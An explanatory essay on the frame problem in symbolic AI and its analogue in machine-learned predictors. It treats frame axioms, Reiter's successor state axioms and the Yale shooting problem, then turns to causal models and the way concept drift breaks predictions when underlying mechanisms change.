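# The frame problem in learned systems when causes change

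## What was the frame problem, and how much of it was solved?

The frame problem in artificial intelligence is the difficulty of describing what an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969, when they were trying to build reasoning programs out of formal logic. Such a program describes the world as a set of logical sentences and deduces what the world will be like after an action. It is easy to write down what the action changes, but the program cannot deduce that nearly everything else stays the same unless somebody states this fact by fact.

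Philosophers later borrowed the name for a larger question, how any thinker works out which of its beliefs an event bears on. Machine learning has since produced what seems to be another version of the problem. A model that learns from data is reliable only while the processes that generate the data stay the same, and nobody writes that condition down. A pandemic or a new drug can change those processes. How far the comparison holds depends on what the original problem was and which parts of it the logicians solved.

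### Painting and moving

A small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has one object, A, which is red and stands in the house. Two rules give the effects of actions:

- After someone paints x the colour c, x has the colour c.
- After someone moves x to the place p, x is at p.

Suppose someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but a program can deduce from the two rules only that A is in the garden. The first rule establishes that A is blue just after the painting, and neither rule settles whether moving a thing changes its colour. Both rules could hold in a world where carrying A outdoors turns it green. A deduction is valid only if its conclusion holds in every world where the premises hold, so the program cannot deduce that A is still blue.

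The repair is to add frame axioms. A frame axiom is a statement that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged, and this example needs two:

- If x has the colour c, it still has it after someone moves x.
- If x is at p, it is still there after someone paints x.

Now the expected conclusion follows, but a realistic program would need a great many of these axioms. M actions and N properties make M × N action-property pairs, and since most actions change very little, almost every pair needs its own axiom. If a program has 100 actions and 500 properties, and each action changes three properties, then 300 of the 50,000 pairs are effects and the other 49,700 need frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in a set of teaching slides called *Actions*, put the total at about twice the number of pairs, because a yes-or-no fact needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. Their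 examples of events that don't change an object's colour include opening a door, using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada.

A single axiom that anything blue stays blue would be false, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels*. It would avoid the repetition, but a program that can paint things red should not include it.

### A default that classical logic cannot hold

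People seem to rely on the law of inertia, the default assumption that a fact persists unless there is reason to think it changed. It would replace the 49,700 axioms with one. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion.

Suppose the program has proved that A is still blue after the move, and is then told that the move ended in a pot of red paint. A person would drop the old conclusion. In classical logic the old proof still stands, because all its premises are still there, and the new information only produces a contradiction. A programmer could add the exception to the rule, so that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged unless it lands in paint. But this covers only that one exception, and every time the program uses the rule, it must prove that the object did not land in paint. A usable default has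 to apply whenever no exception is known.

Around 1980 several researchers built non-monotonic logics to allow this. Raymond Reiter's default logic added rules of the form "given α, and no proof that β is false, conclude γ". McCarthy's method, circumscription, labels exceptions as abnormal and considers only the interpretations of the axioms in which as little as possible is abnormal. Databases already used a similar but simpler idea. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, a system that finds no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna in its data answers that there is none. For the frame problem, it seemed obvious to assume that every fact stays true after every action unless something is abnormal about that fact and that action in that situation, and then to minimize abnormality.

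### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried the recipe on a scenario with four axioms. A person is alive at the start. Loading a gun makes it loaded. Shooting someone with a loaded gun leaves that person dead, which counts as an abnormality in the persistence of being alive. Everything that is not abnormal persists. Someone then loads the gun, waits, and fires it at the person. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the person should be dead.

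The logics did not yield that result. Two readings of the axioms turn out to be equally economical:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the shot ends a life |
| Unintended reading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive | the gun unloads itself during the wait |

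Every reading contains at least one abnormality. Either the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and being alive fails to persist, or the gun has somehow become unloaded, and being loaded fails to persist. Both readings are minimal, so a logic whose conclusions must hold in every minimal reading implies only that the person is dead or alive. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with circumscription, Reiter's default logic and a non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent.

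Hanks and McDermott also worked out why people never consider the second reading. People reach the intended reading by starting at the beginning and assuming normality at each step, so the abnormality comes as late as possible. To reach the second, they would have to start at the end, with the person alive, and reason backwards. None of the three logics could express a preference for late abnormalities, though Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz were already proposing logics that could. This did little to reassure Hanks and McDermott, who thought the conclusions came entirely from the preference and the new logics only formalized it. They added that the preference is not always right. For example, if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Facts persist for different lengths of time, and the law of inertia doesn't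 specify how long.

Another repair relies on the fact that nothing caused the gun to unload. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI describes a 1999 version by Hudson Turner, in which every fact that holds must have a cause, and a fact that already had a cause and simply persists counts as caused. This allows the gun to stay loaded during the wait and rules out the unwanted reading, in which it unloads without a cause.

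Reiter's own default survived too. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz recounts that researchers distrusted it for years, until work on logic programming and on satisfiability solvers (programs that search for a way to make a set of formulas true) vindicated it. By 2001 it had inspired a rule in a working program, the RCS/USA Advisor (Lifschitz 2012, *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*). Under this rule, a signal on a wire keeps its value at the next time step unless the program can derive that it does not.

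### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published what he called "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)", which needs no default reasoning. Reiter organises the rules by fact instead of by action. For each fact that can change, he lists every condition under which an action makes the fact true and every condition under which an action makes it false. The key step is to assume that both lists are complete. It follows that the fact holds after an action exactly when either the action made it true, or it already held and the action did not make it false.

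Write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For colour, if painting is the only thing that alters it, the successor state axiom is:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c)]

In words, x has colour c after action a if and only if a was the act of painting x that colour, or x already had that colour and a was not the act of painting it another colour. In the example, A is blue after the painting because the first condition holds. The first condition fails after the move, since moving is not painting. The second holds because A was already blue and the move did not paint it another colour, so A is still blue. The only extra premise is that differently named actions are different actions.

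The axiom applies to every action a, so it covers moving without mentioning it. All the frame axioms for colour follow from it, including those for phone calls and elections. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a thing is broken after an action if the action dropped it and it was fragile, if a bomb next to it exploded, or if it was already broken and the action was not a repair.

Successor state axioms greatly reduce the number of axioms needed. The program with 100 actions and 500 properties now needs 500 of them, plus 100 axioms stating when each action is possible and the statements that keep the action names distinct. Each successor state axiom grows only with the number of actions that affect its fact, usually a handful.

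The drawback is the completeness assumption. If someone moves A into the pot of red paint, the axiom above entails that A is still blue, and will go on entailing this until a person notices the error and rewrites the axiom. The two original rules left the colour open. Brachman and Levesque list further restrictions on this simple version: actions have fixed effects, they happen one at a time, and there are no hidden events from outside.

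### Indirect effects and unlisted conditions

The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects. If you walk into a room, for example, your shirt is now in the room too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI gives a less trivial example from Fangzhen Lin, in which a suitcase with two locks is open exactly when both locks are open. Suppose the left lock is already open and someone opens the right one. No rule lists opening the suitcase as an effect of turning a lock, so the default assumption of inertia implies that the suitcase stays closed. The link between the locks and the lid has to override that default.

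Such links can also lead to false predictions. For example, the rule "if the ignition is on and the battery is not dead, the engine runs" is logically equivalent to "if the ignition is on and the engine is not running, the battery is dead." The second form can explain why a car failed to start, but it gives the wrong prediction when someone turns the key in a healthy car. The engine was off, so by inertia it stays off, and the rule then implies that the battery has just died. Ordinary implication has no causal direction, and logicians found that they needed one. Turner supplied it by writing the rule as a causal statement, in which the ignition and a live battery cause the engine to run. This statement does not imply a cause for a dead battery.

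The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's example was that turning the ignition key starts the car, unless the battery is dead, the tank is empty, somebody has removed the engine, or one of countless other things is wrong. He made the same point with the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person rowboat, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Nothing in the puzzle's wording rules out a bridge half a mile upstream, and if the setter excludes bridges, a solver can propose a helicopter. The solver can also object to the official answer because the boat might leak or have no oars.

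Non-monotonic logics help in one modest way. A programmer can add an exception later without rewriting the general rule, but someone still has to discover the exception.

### Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

Dennett illustrated these difficulties with a story. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has stored this fact but does not infer that moving the wagon will move the bomb too.

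Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before it acts. R1D1 faces the same wagon and proves that pulling it out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is partway through a proof about how often the wheels will turn. So the designers build R2D1, which sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the door and does nothing until the bomb goes off again. While it sits there, the designers shout at it, and it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, adding each one to a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant.

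R1 failed because of the ramification problem, and R1D1 because checking everything that stays the same took too long. R2D1 illustrates Dennett's main point, that a system saves no time by dismissing a fact if it has to examine the fact first. People making a midnight snack somehow leave nearly everything they know unexamined, yet they would notice at once if the beer glass were glued to the shelf.

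Dennett denied that the frame problem was the old problem of induction, the problem of what past experience entitles anyone to expect. Even if his robot R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves, it would still have to find the second number among all the others before time ran out. In 1991 James Fetzer called the frame problem a special case of induction, a claim that Hayes disputed and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as highly controversial. Dennett's argument seems right given its assumption that the robot's probabilities are correct and up to date, but a system can also fail because the probabilities it learned are out of date.

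Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, raised the same worry about updating beliefs. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it must update its beliefs about what has changed. The cup has moved and the room temperature has not changed, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Fodor called the problem of deciding when to stop checking "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Most symbolic AI programs use what McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy, changing the entries they know to be affected and leaving the rest alone. This takes little computation, but a program that updates only the cup's position will have the wrong position for the spoon.

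It is natural to reply that the robot should check only what is relevant. Relevance, however, depends on the task. For making tea, what counts is that the robot can now fill the cup, and for cleaning the cupboard it is the patch of shelf the cup was standing on. One could write rules that tell the robot which context it is in, but Hubert Dreyfus objected that those rules would need a wider context to pick out their own relevant features, and so on without end. Fodor thought the trouble went all the way down. In working out the consequences of an action, as in testing a scientific theory, anything at all might turn out to matter, so any boundary drawn in advance could be in the wrong place. (He also doubted, with an invented property he called being a "fridgeon", that most things do stay the same when something happens.)

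Parts of this problem have decent answers. A large store of facts is no obstacle in itself, since a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins among billions in a fraction of a second. But someone has to think of searching for that combination. People make mistakes too, so perhaps a machine needs only a rough limit on what it considers. Fodor accepted that people make mistakes, but asked how the machine is to choose the limit, which was his original question.

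### Which part counts as solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the technical problem more or less solved. Logicians have several workable ways to represent non-effects concisely, including Reiter's. They also have reasonable treatments of ramifications, most of which use explicit causal rules. The qualification problem has had less attention, and its open-ended core remains unsolved. The problem of relevance has no agreed solution. Dreyfus and others held that it disappears if we stop thinking of the mind as a store of sentences, but Dreyfus did not explain how people pick out what is relevant.

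The encyclopedia's entry on logic-based AI is more critical of the philosophers, who it says stretched the term to cover all of common sense and so lost touch with the real logical problems. That is a fair complaint about the name, but it doesn't make the larger problem any easier. Reiter's method succeeds on the narrow problem only if a person has correctly listed the facts that can change and the causes of change. The same entry notes that the designer of a planning program chooses those facts much as a statistician chooses the variables for a model, which connects the frame problem to statistical modeling.

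### Terms for prediction and for causes

A breakdown service might record, for each winter morning, whether it was freezing and whether a customer's car started. A model trained on these records would predict the outcome, Y (whether the car starts), from the inputs, X (whether it is freezing). A trained predictor is a function from inputs to a predicted outcome. A training procedure has adjusted its internal numbers until its average error on past records is small.

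P(X) is how often each input occurs. Suppose 30% of the recorded mornings were freezing. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is how likely each outcome is for a given input. Suppose cars started on 80% of freezing mornings and 98% of milder ones. The overall rate of starting is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.98 = 92.6%. A predictor that has learned these records well will give a 0.8 probability of starting on a freezing morning, and calculating that number doesn't require knowing why cars fail in the cold.

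A structural causal model does represent the why. It consists of a list of variables and, for each one, an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes and a noise term U, which stands for every influence the model leaves out:

- Temperature := U₁
- Charge := f(Temperature, U₂)
- Starts := g(Charge, U₃)

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse, which is how Turner had to read the rule about the ignition. Each equation describes one mechanism, the process that sets a variable's value given its direct causes. Cold draining a battery is one mechanism, and a charged battery turning an engine is another. The predictor's 80% depends on both, although its data doesn't include battery charge. The equations are separate so that one can change while the others stay the same. Judea Pearl describes an intervention this way, as an outside change that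 replaces a single mechanism.

A causal regime is the set of variables and mechanisms that generate the data during some period. The breakdown service's winters belong to one regime if the same variables and equations produced every row of the record.

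## Do systems that learn from data still face the frame problem?

Suppose the breakdown service trains its predictor on ten winters of records and uses it in the eleventh. On a freezing morning the predictor gives a 0.8 probability that a customer's car will start. The figure is correct only if cars still start on 80% of freezing mornings, so anyone who relies on it makes an assumption:

- For every input x and outcome y, P(Y = y | X = x) is the same now as in the training records, whatever has happened since.

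This assumption works as a blanket frame axiom. An ordinary frame axiom covers one action and one fact, whereas this one holds conditional probabilities constant through every event between training and use, including events nobody has thought of. The assumption does not require P(X) to stay the same. If the eleventh winter is harsh and 60% of mornings are freezing instead of 30%, the overall rate of starting falls from 92.6% to 87.2%, but the probability of starting on a freezing morning is still 0.8.

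The frame problem was originally the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action does not change. A trained predictor needs no such statements, because it keeps giving the same answers to the same inputs until someone changes its parameters. This amounts to assuming that the causes behind its training data stay the same, so its answers can be wrong when those causes change.

### Nowhere to write an exception

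Suppose carmakers start fitting a battery that holds its charge in the cold, and 94% of cars now start on freezing mornings. The service's mechanics know about the new battery. If their program used a non-monotonic logic, they could add a sentence making cars with this battery an exception, and the program would withdraw its old conclusion. In a program that used classical logic, the new information would produce a contradiction, which would at least be a sign that something was wrong. The predictor's only input is whether it is freezing, so it still returns 0.8.

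The philosopher Eric Lormand, in Fetzer's collection *Epistemology and Cognition* (1991), imagines a computer called C3P that keeps track of a bomb on a wagon. C3P stores one sentence, that the bomb is on the wagon from time 1 onward, so it doesn't have to check at every moment that the bomb is still there. If it learns that someone took the bomb off at time 100, it replaces "onward" with "to time 99". A trained predictor likewise applies every probability it has learned indefinitely, but it has no equivalent way to record that one stopped holding at a certain time.

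The mechanics can work around this by overriding the predictor by hand, or by retraining it once they have records of enough freezing mornings with the new battery. They can also add battery type to the inputs, but then the assumption applies to P(Y | X, battery type) and will fail when something else changes. With a language model, someone can at least describe the change in the prompt, but the model may not act on it.

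### Pearl's surgery on mechanisms

A structural causal model can represent the exception. Suppose the service has also measured battery charge and found that 20% of batteries are flat on freezing mornings, and that cars start 99% of the time with a charged battery and 4% with a flat one. These figures give the earlier 80%, since 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8. If laboratory tests show that only 5% of the new batteries go flat in the cold, the service can replace the mechanism for charge and keep the one for starting. The new figure is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.04, or about 94%, and the service can calculate it before the first freezing morning.

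Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, made this kind of replacement the basis of a general account of actions. His example is a firing squad. The court may order an execution (U). The captain signals if the court orders it (C), riflemen A and B each shoot if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies (D) if either of them shoots:

- C := U
- A := C
- B := C
- D := A or B

If the captain gives no signal and rifleman A decides to shoot anyway, adding those two facts to the equations produces a contradiction, because A := C implies that A doesn't shoot without a signal. Pearl's procedure replaces the equation for A, which is the mechanism the rifleman has violated, with A := true and keeps the other equations. B doesn't shoot because there is no signal, but the prisoner dies because A shoots.

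Pearl calls this replacement "surgery", and it separates seeing from doing. If we see A shoot, the original equations still hold, so we can conclude that the captain signalled and that B shot too. We can conclude neither if we make A shoot, because the equation that tied A's shot to the signal is gone.

The model doesn't list the effects of A's disobedience or state that B is unaffected. Both follow from the equations that remain. Pearl contrasts this with STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, in which every action comes with a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. STRIPS also performs surgery, but on facts rather than equations. Its programmer has to put the prisoner's death on the list for "A shoots", whereas in Pearl's model it is enough to specify the direct effect, and the rest follows. Similarly, when the robot takes a teacup with a spoon in it from a cupboard, the spoon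 moves too if an equation sets its position from the cup's. In effect, Pearl applies the law of inertia to mechanisms instead of facts. Any number of facts may change after an action, but every equation that the action did not replace persists by default.

The equations need a direction for this to work. Suppose one circuit has Y := X or Z and W := not Y, and another has W := not (X or Z) and Y := not W. The two are equivalent as plain logical formulas. But if someone forces Y to 0, W becomes 1 in the first circuit, while in the second W still depends only on X and Z.

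Each variable must also have exactly one mechanism that sets it, or "make A true" would not identify the equation to delete. Pearl admits that equations in general don't come in this form, and mentions the voltage divider as a counterexample. Suppose a 12-volt battery drives a current I through two 1,000-ohm resistors in series, and V is the voltage at the point between them. The first resistor gives the equation 12 − V = 1,000 × I, and the second gives V = 1,000 × I. Either equation could count as the mechanism that sets V or the one that sets I. If someone sets V to 3 volts, deleting the first equation gives a current of 3 milliamps, and deleting the second gives 9. An engineer could produce either result, by replacing the first resistor or the second, so "set V to 3 volts" doesn't specify which equation to delete.

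Pearl thinks people nevertheless picture the world in the required form, with one mechanism per variable, because they understand "raise taxes" or "make him laugh" without asking which mechanism to alter. This is decent evidence about how people think, but it does not show that each column in a company's database will have its own mechanism.

### Glymour's android

Pearl's argument starts from an existing causal model. The philosopher Clark Glymour considers how a machine could get one. In *Android Epistemology for Babies*, Glymour (2000) restates the frame problem as the problem of how an android can feasibly acquire and use causal knowledge, though he admits that this is rather far from the original.

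Part of the difficulty is that most associations are not causal, so they are no use for planning. When Glymour's daughter was a baby, she kicked and cried when she was hungry, and only the crying brought a parent. At night the lights came on before the parent arrived, but they did not bring the parent. A system could use the lights to predict the parent's arrival very well, but its predictions would fail if the family put the lights on a timer.

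Glymour suggests that an android could begin with a small set of features and record which of them occur together and in what order, including what follows its own actions. It would then look for associations that disappear when it takes a third feature into account. In the breakdown records, temperature is associated with whether a car starts, but not among cars with equally charged batteries. The android could infer that cold affects starting only through the battery. Such inferences rely on the Markov condition, which is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects. By repeating the procedure with new and more abstract features, the android would build a map of causes. It would then need to consider only a few possible causes and effects when planning an action, which would partly solve the problem of relevance.

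The method is reliable only if no unnoticed common cause produces the associations, which Glymour calls a "closed world" assumption. An android that could not observe a parent waking up might well conclude that the lights bring the parent. Glymour thinks that the assumption is often false but that the android will eventually find out. It may discover a new feature that accounts for the association, or it may change one feature itself and find that the other does not change. Either way it needs data beyond its existing records, which a predictor trained once on a fixed table does not collect.

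A correct map of causes can go out of date. An android that knew every common cause in the breakdown records would still be wrong about the new battery, because it could know all the causes in one causal regime without knowing whether that regime would last. Glymour offers the proposal only as a sketch, and says he hasn't a clue how his daughter put together everything she knows.

### Fridgeons, grue and model years

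Whether things stay the same also depends on the vocabulary that describes them. Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his fridge is on at that time. Switching the fridge on therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe, and it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most facts unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which applies only to green things before some date and only to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date was also grue, so the evidence up to then supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", but the two claims make different predictions about emeralds after it. Induction and the law of inertia both work only with the right predicates.

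Ordinary data can raise the same problem as these contrived words. Suppose the service has records from only one winter, in 2025, and wants to account for each car's age. It could use a column for age or one for model year. Within that winter the two columns carry the same information, since every 2015 car is ten years old, so a predictor based on either can fit the records equally well.

Five winters later, the 2015 cars are fifteen years old. If cars fail because they wear out, the predictor based on age is still right, but the one based on model year gives the 2015 cars the failure rate they had at ten. If the 2015 cars failed because that year's starter motors were bad, the predictor based on model year is still right and the one based on age is wrong. The table from the first winter doesn't show which relation will persist.

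Lormand argues that a program can handle fridgeons by keeping the word in a dictionary, storing only basic facts such as whether the fridge is on, and working out the fridgeon facts when it needs them. Switching on the fridge then changes only one stored fact. This avoids needless updates, but it doesn't help anyone choose between age and model year, because either can be defined from the other if the date is known. Lormand agrees with Fodor that nobody knows how to formalize what makes a predicate suitable for induction, and treats the question of what to infer from what as a separate "basic learning problem", which is most of what a system that learns from data has to solve.

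### Neural networks and relevance

Philosophers who identify the frame problem with relevance have different doubts about learning machines. In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) took the problem to be how to model people's ability to see the relevant consequences of an event. They concluded that it was no less serious for neural networks than for classical programs, although some people had claimed that networks would manage it easily. Networks spread each piece of information across many units, and Haselager and Van Rappard questioned whether this could work for large amounts of complexly structured information. That doubt about scale is much less convincing now, since today's language models are neural networks and can work through long programs and proofs.

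Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, reports a broader criticism from Dreyfus and others that most AI research, whether it uses neural networks or logic, has side-stepped the problem by assuming closed worlds with few contexts, where a designer can list in advance everything that might matter. In an open world, a program faces a regress of contexts. In Dreyfus's example, a program must already have recognised a face before it can identify two dots in a picture as eyes. To recognise the face, it must tell features from shadows, which requires a wider context, such as a domestic scene where it can expect faces.

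This regress looks like a problem for explicit rules, since image classifiers now find eyes without anyone writing rules for contexts. But Wheeler also divides the frame problem into two parts, acting fluently within a context and coping with new contexts when nobody can say how many there might be. The second part applies directly to trained predictors, because a new causal regime is a context missing from their training data.

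Dreyfus's remedy, taken from Martin Heidegger, is to explain intelligence by skills instead of stored representations. In Wheeler's example, a skilled driver experiences a punctured tyre first as an interruption to the drive, and only then as a lump of rubber with a certain mass. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, objects that Dreyfus is too hasty. Whether or not intelligence needs representations, skills do not remove the assumption of persistence. Dreyfus, quoted by Wheeler, describes a skill as "a readiness to deal with what normally shows up" in a kind of situation, so someone who acquires a skill under one set of causes is ready for what was normal then.

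More recently, Miracchi (2020) argued in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* that the problem lies in computation itself. One example is the rule that you bring a gift when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may be spoken or emailed, and the gift may be wine or a toy for the colleague's child. If the colleague is also a close friend, the same words might be a request for advice on how to invite somebody else. Miracchi concludes that no formal procedure for turning sights and sounds into movements can capture the rule, because what counts as an invitation depends on relations between people and their surroundings, while a computation depends only on the form of its inputs. Miracchi proposes studying how computation, a body and an environment together produce sensitivity to relevance, starting with simple robots.

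Part of the evidence for this was a 2020 judgement, now out of date, that deep networks did not readily transfer to novel problems. Language models routinely handle the kind of variation in wording that the dinner example relies on. But Miracchi's point about relations still applies to the breakdown service, because what the predictor's output is about depends on things outside the predictor. Its output of 0.8 was correct for cars with the old batteries, and nothing inside the predictor changed when the batteries did.

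### Is it still the frame problem?

Glymour reports that Hayes adamantly resisted other formulations of the frame problem. By the early 1990s, related problems included the persistence, inertia, holism and relevance problems, among many others. Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, remarked that this growth in names itself resembled a frame problem. Hayes and his co-author Kenneth Ford regarded many of these problems as distinct. Harnad preferred to trace them to symbols that have meaning only for the people who interpret them. On this view, a frame problem appears whenever new data show that people have credited a program with more understanding than it has. For example, a program that seemed to know all about a room might behave as if everything in the room ceased to exist when someone left.

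If the frame problem is a case of induction, as Fetzer claims, the comparison with learned systems is trivial, because learning from data is induction. *Frame Problem* (Fetzer, 2005) develops the argument from a remark by Bertrand Russell. The future will not be like the past in every respect, and it will trivially be like the past in some respect, so the task is to find which respects. For Fetzer this means finding laws of nature, and prediction is safe only for closed systems, where the description includes every factor that affects the outcome. An atom of polonium-218 is one example, because its chance of decaying in any 3.05 minutes is one half regardless of the weather or the day of the week. A car on a freezing morning is not a closed system if the records leave out its battery.

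According to Fetzer, Hayes replied that the frame problem is about how to express inferences about the future, not how to justify them, though he accepted that a solution requires a theory of causation. Hayes seems to be right about the original problem, because a logician who knew exactly what every action left unchanged would still have needed a short way to write it down. Lormand makes a similar point by distinguishing a smart system from a well-informed one. There were too many frame axioms, whether or not they were true. By this standard, a predictor that returns 0.8 after the new battery arrives is ill-informed rather than facing the frame problem, and its owners need facts about batteries.

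This is the best objection to the comparison, and it is right about the narrow problem. A system that learns from data doesn't need anyone to write out non-effects, and a predictor that computes one function doesn't have to search through implications as Dennett's second robot does. But Lormand also counts the form in which a system stores its information as part of being smart, and the predictor's form is defective. C3P can use the information that someone moved the bomb, but the predictor has no way to take in what the mechanics know about the battery.

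Learned systems also face the qualification problem, almost unchanged. Just as McCarthy could not list everything that might stop a car from starting, nobody can list everything that might change how often cars start in the cold. Reiter's axioms have the same weakness, since each is correct only while its list of causes is complete. But a programmer can find the axiom for colour, see which causes it lists and add the pot of paint. A predictor's numbers contain no such list, so the mechanics would have to work out which of its predictions the new battery affects.

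## How does a change in causes differ from a change in inputs?

A harsh winter and a new battery both change the breakdown service's records, but only the battery makes the predictor wrong. Machine learning researchers usually call both "concept drift", which means any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, give the standard subdivision, in which a change in P(X) is "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) is "real drift". If only P(X) changes, the change is an input shift, and a model that learned P(Y|X) correctly is still right.

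This subdivision is based on what the data look like. Very different events in the world can leave the data looking the same, and some of the most damaging events are barely visible in the inputs.

### One marker and three changes

Suppose a hospital tests its patients' blood for a marker, which is either high or low. The marker is high in 20% of patients, and 40% of those patients have a heart attack within five years. Among the rest the figure is 5%, so 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12% of all patients have one. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of 40% for a high marker and 5% for a low one. Then one of these things happens:

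- The population becomes sicker. Half of all patients now have a high marker, which still carries a 40% risk.
- A protective drug arrives. It cuts the risk in the high group to 10% and does not affect the marker.
- A cosmetic drug arrives. It brings the marker down to low in half of the high group and does nothing for their risk.

| | Patients with a high marker | True risk if high | True risk if low | Heart attacks overall | Heart attacks the model predicts |
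|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| Sicker population | 50% | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Protective drug | 20% | 10% | 5% | 6% | 12% |
| Cosmetic drug | 10% | 40% | 8.9% | 12% | 8.5% |

The sicker population is the only case where the inputs look alarming, but it is also the only one where every prediction stays right. With the protective drug, the inputs look the same as before, but the model predicts four times the true risk for the high group. With the cosmetic drug, the inputs look healthier. Of every 100 patients, 10 now have a low marker but still have a 40% risk, and they join 80 whose risk really is 5%. The low group therefore has 8 heart attacks among 90 people, or 8.9%. The model forecasts fewer heart attacks than before, although the actual number hasn't changed.

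Whether the jump to 50% is harmless depends on its cause. Suppose nobody's health changes, but the hospital buys a more sensitive analyser. It gives a high reading for everyone who had one before and for another 30 in every 100 patients, regardless of their risk. The inputs are identical to those of the sicker population, but the true risk for a patient with a high reading is (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 19%.

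*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented case of this kind. A model that predicts sepsis works well in one hospital and badly in another. Investigators see that the inputs differ and try importance weighting, which counts training patients more heavily the more they resemble the new ones, but it barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different data in each, and the right remedy was to calibrate the measurements. The blood marker example shows why weighting fails. Giving high-marker patients more weight increases their share of the training data but leaves their recorded risk at 40%.

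### Five kinds of drift

A structural causal model offers a way to sort these events by what happened rather than by how the data look. In such a model the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | direct causes of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | direct causes of Vₙ)

*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) points out that if the joint distribution changes, at least one of these factors must have changed. To tell which, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a variable's mechanism has changed if the variable changes but its direct causes do not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to classify drift into five kinds.

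**Exogenous drift** is a change in the distribution of a variable that has no causes in the model. A harsh winter is one example, since nothing in the breakdown service's model causes the temperature. P(X) changes, but P(Y|X) stays the same if the variable is one of the model's inputs.

**Endogenous drift** is a change in the mechanism of a variable that does have causes in the model. The new battery is an example, because it changes how charge depends on temperature. Barboza and colleagues prove what follows if the outcome's own mechanism stays the same:

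- The probability of the outcome given all its direct causes does not change. Cars still start 99% of the time with a charged battery and 4% with a flat one.
- The probability of the outcome given something further upstream may change. On freezing mornings it went from 80% to 94%.
- The probability of the outcome given an effect of the altered variable stays the same if that effect blocks every path between the altered variable and the outcome. Otherwise it may change.

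For example, if charge affects starting only through the voltage at the starter motor, a predictor that uses this voltage is safe, but one that uses the headlights is not. Suppose the headlights are dim whenever the battery is flat, and also on 5% of mornings when it is charged, because some bulbs are old. With the old battery, dim headlights on a freezing morning usually meant a flat battery, and only 20% of those cars started. With the new battery, old bulbs cause about half of the cases of dim headlights, and 50% of those cars start.

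Endogenous drift is therefore just an input shift for a model whose inputs are exactly the outcome's direct causes. If the service had measured charge and used it as the input, the new battery would have led to fewer flat batteries in the input data, and every prediction would have stayed right. Barboza and colleagues list endogenous drift among the changes in P(Y|X), which is reasonable for most models in use but depends on what someone chose to measure.

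A change in what causes an input can mislead a model even when the input has no effect on the outcome. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe dementia within two years from a biomarker called p-tau217 and from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. In a clinic that prescribes donepezil only to patients with advanced symptoms, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is close. The same model predicts severe dementia much too early in a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first symptoms. Butler and colleagues suggest dropping the prescription from the inputs and keeping the biomarker, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate at the first clinic.

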